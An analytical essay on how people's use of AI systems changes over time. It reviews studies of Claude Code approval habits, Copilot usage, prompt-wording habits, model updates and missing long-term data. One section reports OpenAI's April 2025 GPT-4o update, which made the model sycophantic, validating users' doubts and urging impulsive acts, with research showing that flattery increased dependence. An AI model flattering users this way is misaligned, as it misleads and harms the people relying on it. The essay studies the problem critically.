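The companies that run AI products have the fullest records of how people actually use them. In 2026, Anthropic and researchers at Microsoft published analyses showing clear differences between light and heavy users, or between new and experienced ones. It is harder to tell whether the experienced users had changed over time.

### Approving actions without reading them

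Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents to them.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests, because a careful reader would also approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

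This looks like people learning to approve requests without reading them, though the late figure may also include more testers who never read any, since such testers may get through 50 requests sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was using the result to argue for its own alternative, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests.

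The habit might form if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A user would then spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous request she found. After hundreds of harmless requests, approving without reading may seem like her best response. If an update makes the agent more reckless, reading may become worthwhile again, but she won't find this out if she no longer reads the requests.

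An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. In the study, a turn is the work Claude does until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for any approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
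| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions per turn could also rise without users becoming more vigilant. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. If the agent runs without asking, each turn may also contain more work, and so more occasions to interrupt. Counting interruptions per action would help separate these explanations.

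The figures also describe an older version of the product. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its main individual and team plans in automatic mode, unless the user had chosen another default. Users now have to act to get approval requests rather than to stop them, so a high rate of delegation is weaker evidence that they trust the agent than it was before.

### Whether users changed or others left

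Experienced users can differ from new ones even if nobody changes. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent act without asking and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product and everyone else stays, the share who let the agent act without asking rises from 20 to 40 per cent, even though nobody has come to trust the agent more.

The February study's comparison of users with different amounts of experience can't rule this out. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start.

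Another study of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that when a session ran into trouble, users whom a classifier rated as novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. If people who abandon sessions are also more likely to stop using the product, the remaining users will look more skilled even if none of them has learned anything.

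The same study found that each prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. But a session counted as expert if the user seemed to know the subject of the task, whether or not she had used Claude Code before. The study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, or fewer than two each on average, so it provides little evidence about how individuals changed.

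In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that long-time users of Claude attempted higher-value tasks and had more successful conversations. It attributed this to habits and strategies they had developed. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the difference in success as about 5 percentage points, or roughly 4 after adjusting for the task, the model, the purpose and the user's country. These adjustments don't account for which users kept using Claude, or for differences between early adopters and people who joined later.

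The best evidence comes from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot, between April and September 2024. The researchers left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most users in the study were probably new. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter. Because this compares people with themselves, users quitting can't create the appearance of change.

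Over the six months, Copilot's users changed much more as a group than they did individually. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. Individual users' messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, as measured by sentence length, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0 to 2 per cent. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large as these changes, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

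Most of the change in how the population used Copilot came from new users, who used it differently from earlier ones. People who became heavy users also differed from the others early on. A chart of Copilot use by experience could therefore have looked like evidence of learning, even though most of the difference was there from the start.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that people used AI for fewer kinds of task and subject over time, with the number falling by about 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters. This suggests that people try several uses and settle on a few, although the number would also fall if they held fewer conversations.

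Averages can also hide changes in individuals. If half the users started writing longer messages and half started writing shorter ones, the average might not change. The measure of completed tasks is weak too, because a language model judged completion, and two human annotators agreed on only 62 per cent of the conversations used to check its judgments. These results come from a general chatbot in 2024. People may change more with an agent that remembers them, or when a single setting determines how much they delegate.

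### Wording that settles within a few sessions

People also settle quickly on how they phrase requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free service for chatting with OpenAI's models. The study separated what each person asked for from the words around it. In "please write a story about a fox, thank you", the task is "a story about a fox", and the rest is wording the person can reuse in other requests.

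For long-term users, they found that after *i* sessions the average number of different tasks was about

0.645*i* + 0.898,

while the average number of different ways of asking was about

1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450.

These formulas give about 4 kinds of task and 2 ways of asking after 5 sessions, and about 14 kinds of task but only 3 or 4 ways of asking after 20. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, the gradual settling largely disappeared, so the settling isn't just a result of having more data.

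Users didn't all settle on the same wording. The models of convention in earlier sections would predict this if early accidents decide which habit forms, but it would also happen if people brought different writing habits with them. Among users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions, the word appeared in 29 per cent of later sessions, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. These users may have repeated what they happened to try first, or they may have been more polite to begin with.

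Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that gives each person her own baseline tendency to use a word. But models of this kind usually assume that the baseline is unrelated to whether the person used the word early on. That assumption fails for a generally polite person, whose manners affect both her early and later sessions. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

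These habits may be closer to O'Connor's private conventions than to shared ones. The model usually understands several phrasings, so a user who finds one that works has little reason to look for another. The dataset, WildChat, identifies people only by scrambled network addresses, which they may share or change. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than typical Copilot users. WildChat users who varied their wording more early on also tended to stay longer, so the long-term users aren't a random sample of those who started.

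### Rewriting prompts for a new model

A new model can make old ways of prompting less useful or make better ones possible. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani and colleagues tested how people respond to a better model. In December 2023, they asked 2,059 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible with an AI image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which they had.

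People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using the older model. To find out why, the researchers ran the same prompts through both models. About half of the improvement came from the newer model doing better with the same prompts, and the rest came from people writing prompts that suited it. Rewriting people's prompts without telling them cancelled a large part of the newer model's advantage.

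Nobody had told the participants that their model was better, so they were adapting to what they saw. But each person used only one version, so nobody had to drop a habit learned on another. The image models are also old now. The experiment is still useful because participants were randomly assigned to models, so we can tell that the model caused the difference in prompts. We can't easily tell that from logs of real use.

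The WildChat service offered GPT-3.5 first and later added GPT-4 with the same interface. Zhu and colleagues found that people who moved to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. A change of model may interrupt a settled habit, much as a mistake can in Young's models. But these users chose to switch, and someone who wants to try a new model may want to try new phrasings anyway. Comparing people whose model changed on a date they didn't choose would give stronger evidence.

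### When a better model makes the team worse

If a user has learned when to trust an AI, an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Suppose an assistant prepares sales figures for ten regions and always gets the north and the south wrong. The user has learned to correct those two. An update then fixes both but introduces an error in the east.

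| | Share of regions the AI gets right | Regions she checks | Share correct in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | North and south | 100% |
| New model, before she notices | 90% | North and south | 90% |
| New model, after she has learned its error | 90% | East | 100% |

The model has improved, but the report gets worse until she learns what has changed. Bansal and colleagues observed this effect in experiments where people worked with an AI adviser whose errors followed a pattern they could learn. When an update made the adviser more accurate but moved its errors to new cases, the team performed worse.

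Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example it is 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent. An update that fixed the north and left the south wrong would also be 90 per cent accurate, but its compatibility would be 100 per cent and the report would stay correct. They proposed training new models with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. It can reduce overall accuracy, so developers may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that is easier to switch to.

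An updated model can break a convention in the same way. The user keeps typing "the short one", but the new model may understand it differently. Stored notes can record that she likes tables but not how the old model interpreted her requests.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some said they had lost a warm and familiar companion, and others said their routines for writing or work no longer gave the same results.

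The complaints show that some people noticed the difference and cared about it a lot, but not how many, because users who liked GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had less reason to post. It's also unclear how much of the loss came from a broken convention, because GPT-5 had a different tone too, and people may have preferred the old one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day, so some early complaints may have been about that fault.

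To help find out why people miss an old model after a switch, researchers could give the same people unlabelled answers from both models straight after the switch and again a month later. If people only miss the old tone, they should keep choosing the old model's answers. If their usual phrases no longer work, their results with the new model should improve as they learn new ones. Even then, people who came to choose the new model might have acquired a taste for it.

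### An update that flattered its users

A model can also adapt to its users as a group when developers train it on users' feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

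In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had, among other changes, added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

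OpenAI had good access to the facts and little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. But it had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. It does show that people can approve of individual answers while the model gets worse by standards many of them would share. Training on approval rewards a model for influencing the people who rate it, as explained earlier, but here the model may only have learned to say what people already liked to hear.

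Later research supports the claim that approval can favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair their relationships with others and more dependent on the AI. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, so training an AI on those ratings would reward the behaviour that caused the harm. But Cheng and colleagues measured reactions to short exchanges, so their results don't show whether people would still like the flattery after months of it.

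### Chatbot words in human speech

People may pick up words from chatbots and use them elsewhere. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues searched transcripts of academic talks on YouTube for words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve". After ChatGPT's release, speakers used these words more often than the earlier trend would predict.

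The timing makes some influence from ChatGPT likely, but the words could have reached the talks in several ways. Many academics speak from notes or slides that they may have written with ChatGPT, in which case they were reading the model's words aloud and hadn't necessarily adopted them. Speakers could also have picked up the words from colleagues or papers without using a chatbot themselves. Some of the words may already have been coming into fashion. Unscripted conversation would be better evidence than talks, and the best test would compare the same people's speech before and after they started using a chatbot.

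Reports of this research sometimes confuse models' language with people's. Beccia and Massaro (2025), in *Co-Adaptation in an Ecosystem of Human–Machine Dyadic Interaction*, begin with an August 2025 *Washington Post* headline that people were starting to talk like ChatGPT. They attribute the finding to a paper by Juzek and Ward, but that paper is about why language models overuse words like "delve", and a model's overuse of a word doesn't by itself show that people have copied it.

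Even a real change in vocabulary would show only that people had adapted to AI systems. People could in turn influence later models if developers trained those models on their speech and writing, but counting words in talks doesn't test this.

### One learner over seven weeks

Case studies follow far fewer people but can show who adapts to whom. Beccia and Massaro introduce a set of studies of one graduate student learning English at a Korean university. The student worked on a piece of scientific writing with ChatGPT-3.5 once a week for seven weeks, in conversations of 11 to 25 turns. The course's software had secretly instructed the model to act as an English writing teacher.

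According to the summary of the studies in *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction* (Massaro and Beccia, 2025), the student and ChatGPT stayed on the same topics throughout. The student chose the topics and ChatGPT explained them at length. They shared some words and sentence patterns within a session, but these mostly faded from one week to the next. Both wrote formally and politely at first, but their styles diverged. The student's messages became shorter and more casual and stopped ending with a goodbye, while ChatGPT kept writing in full, cheerful paragraphs.

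The student also corrected the model more as time went on. In the fifth week, ChatGPT's description of the three parts of a scientific introduction didn't match the one taught in class. The student kept challenging it until ChatGPT gave the version from the course.

ChatGPT adapted within the conversation but kept no memory between sessions, so it couldn't carry the correction into the sixth week. Only the student could learn from one week to the next, which explains why shared wording didn't last. Similarly, in the experiment with GPT-4.1, people had to repeat their corrections from one puzzle to the next.

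The researchers chose this student partly because they had a conversation from each of the seven weeks, so the case doesn't cover students who gave up. One case also can't show why the student's style changed. The student may have been responding to ChatGPT's unnatural replies, as the researchers suggest, or may just have got used to the exercise or tired of it. Massaro and Beccia ask whether shared wording would last longer with a model that remembers earlier sessions. Many current assistants do, so researchers could test this by repeating the exercise with two groups of students and turning memory on for only one.

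### The records that researchers are missing

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that research on language models should give much more attention to how people change over time. Their main concern is harm that can't be seen in any single conversation. For example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, while a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at risk. The amount of text could be the same in both cases, so a safety test that covers one session at a time would miss the difference.

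Like Carroll and colleagues, they object to training methods that treat people's preferences as fixed. The paper compares three ways of studying how people change. Randomised trials can show what a particular kind of chatbot does to people, but they typically last weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use avoid much of this artificiality but can't easily establish causes. Researchers can safely expose simulated users to harmful chatbots, but the simulations become less realistic over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from the training data of the models that produce them.

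Mitchell and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, say that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data and that outside researchers can't study it. This is a problem for most of the evidence in this section. Outsiders can't reanalyse the Claude Code or Copilot records to check which users left, and they can't reliably identify the same person over time in the public WildChat data. Mitchell and colleagues point to projects in which people donate their own chat histories, but volunteers may differ from other users, and conversations can contain very private information.

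Chat histories alone wouldn't be enough either, because they show what someone typed but not how lonely she felt, how well she could work without the AI, or whether her preferences had changed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call for datasets that combine conversations over long periods with repeated measurements of the users. These measurements would have to continue after someone stopped using the AI, since the company's logs of her conversations would end there.
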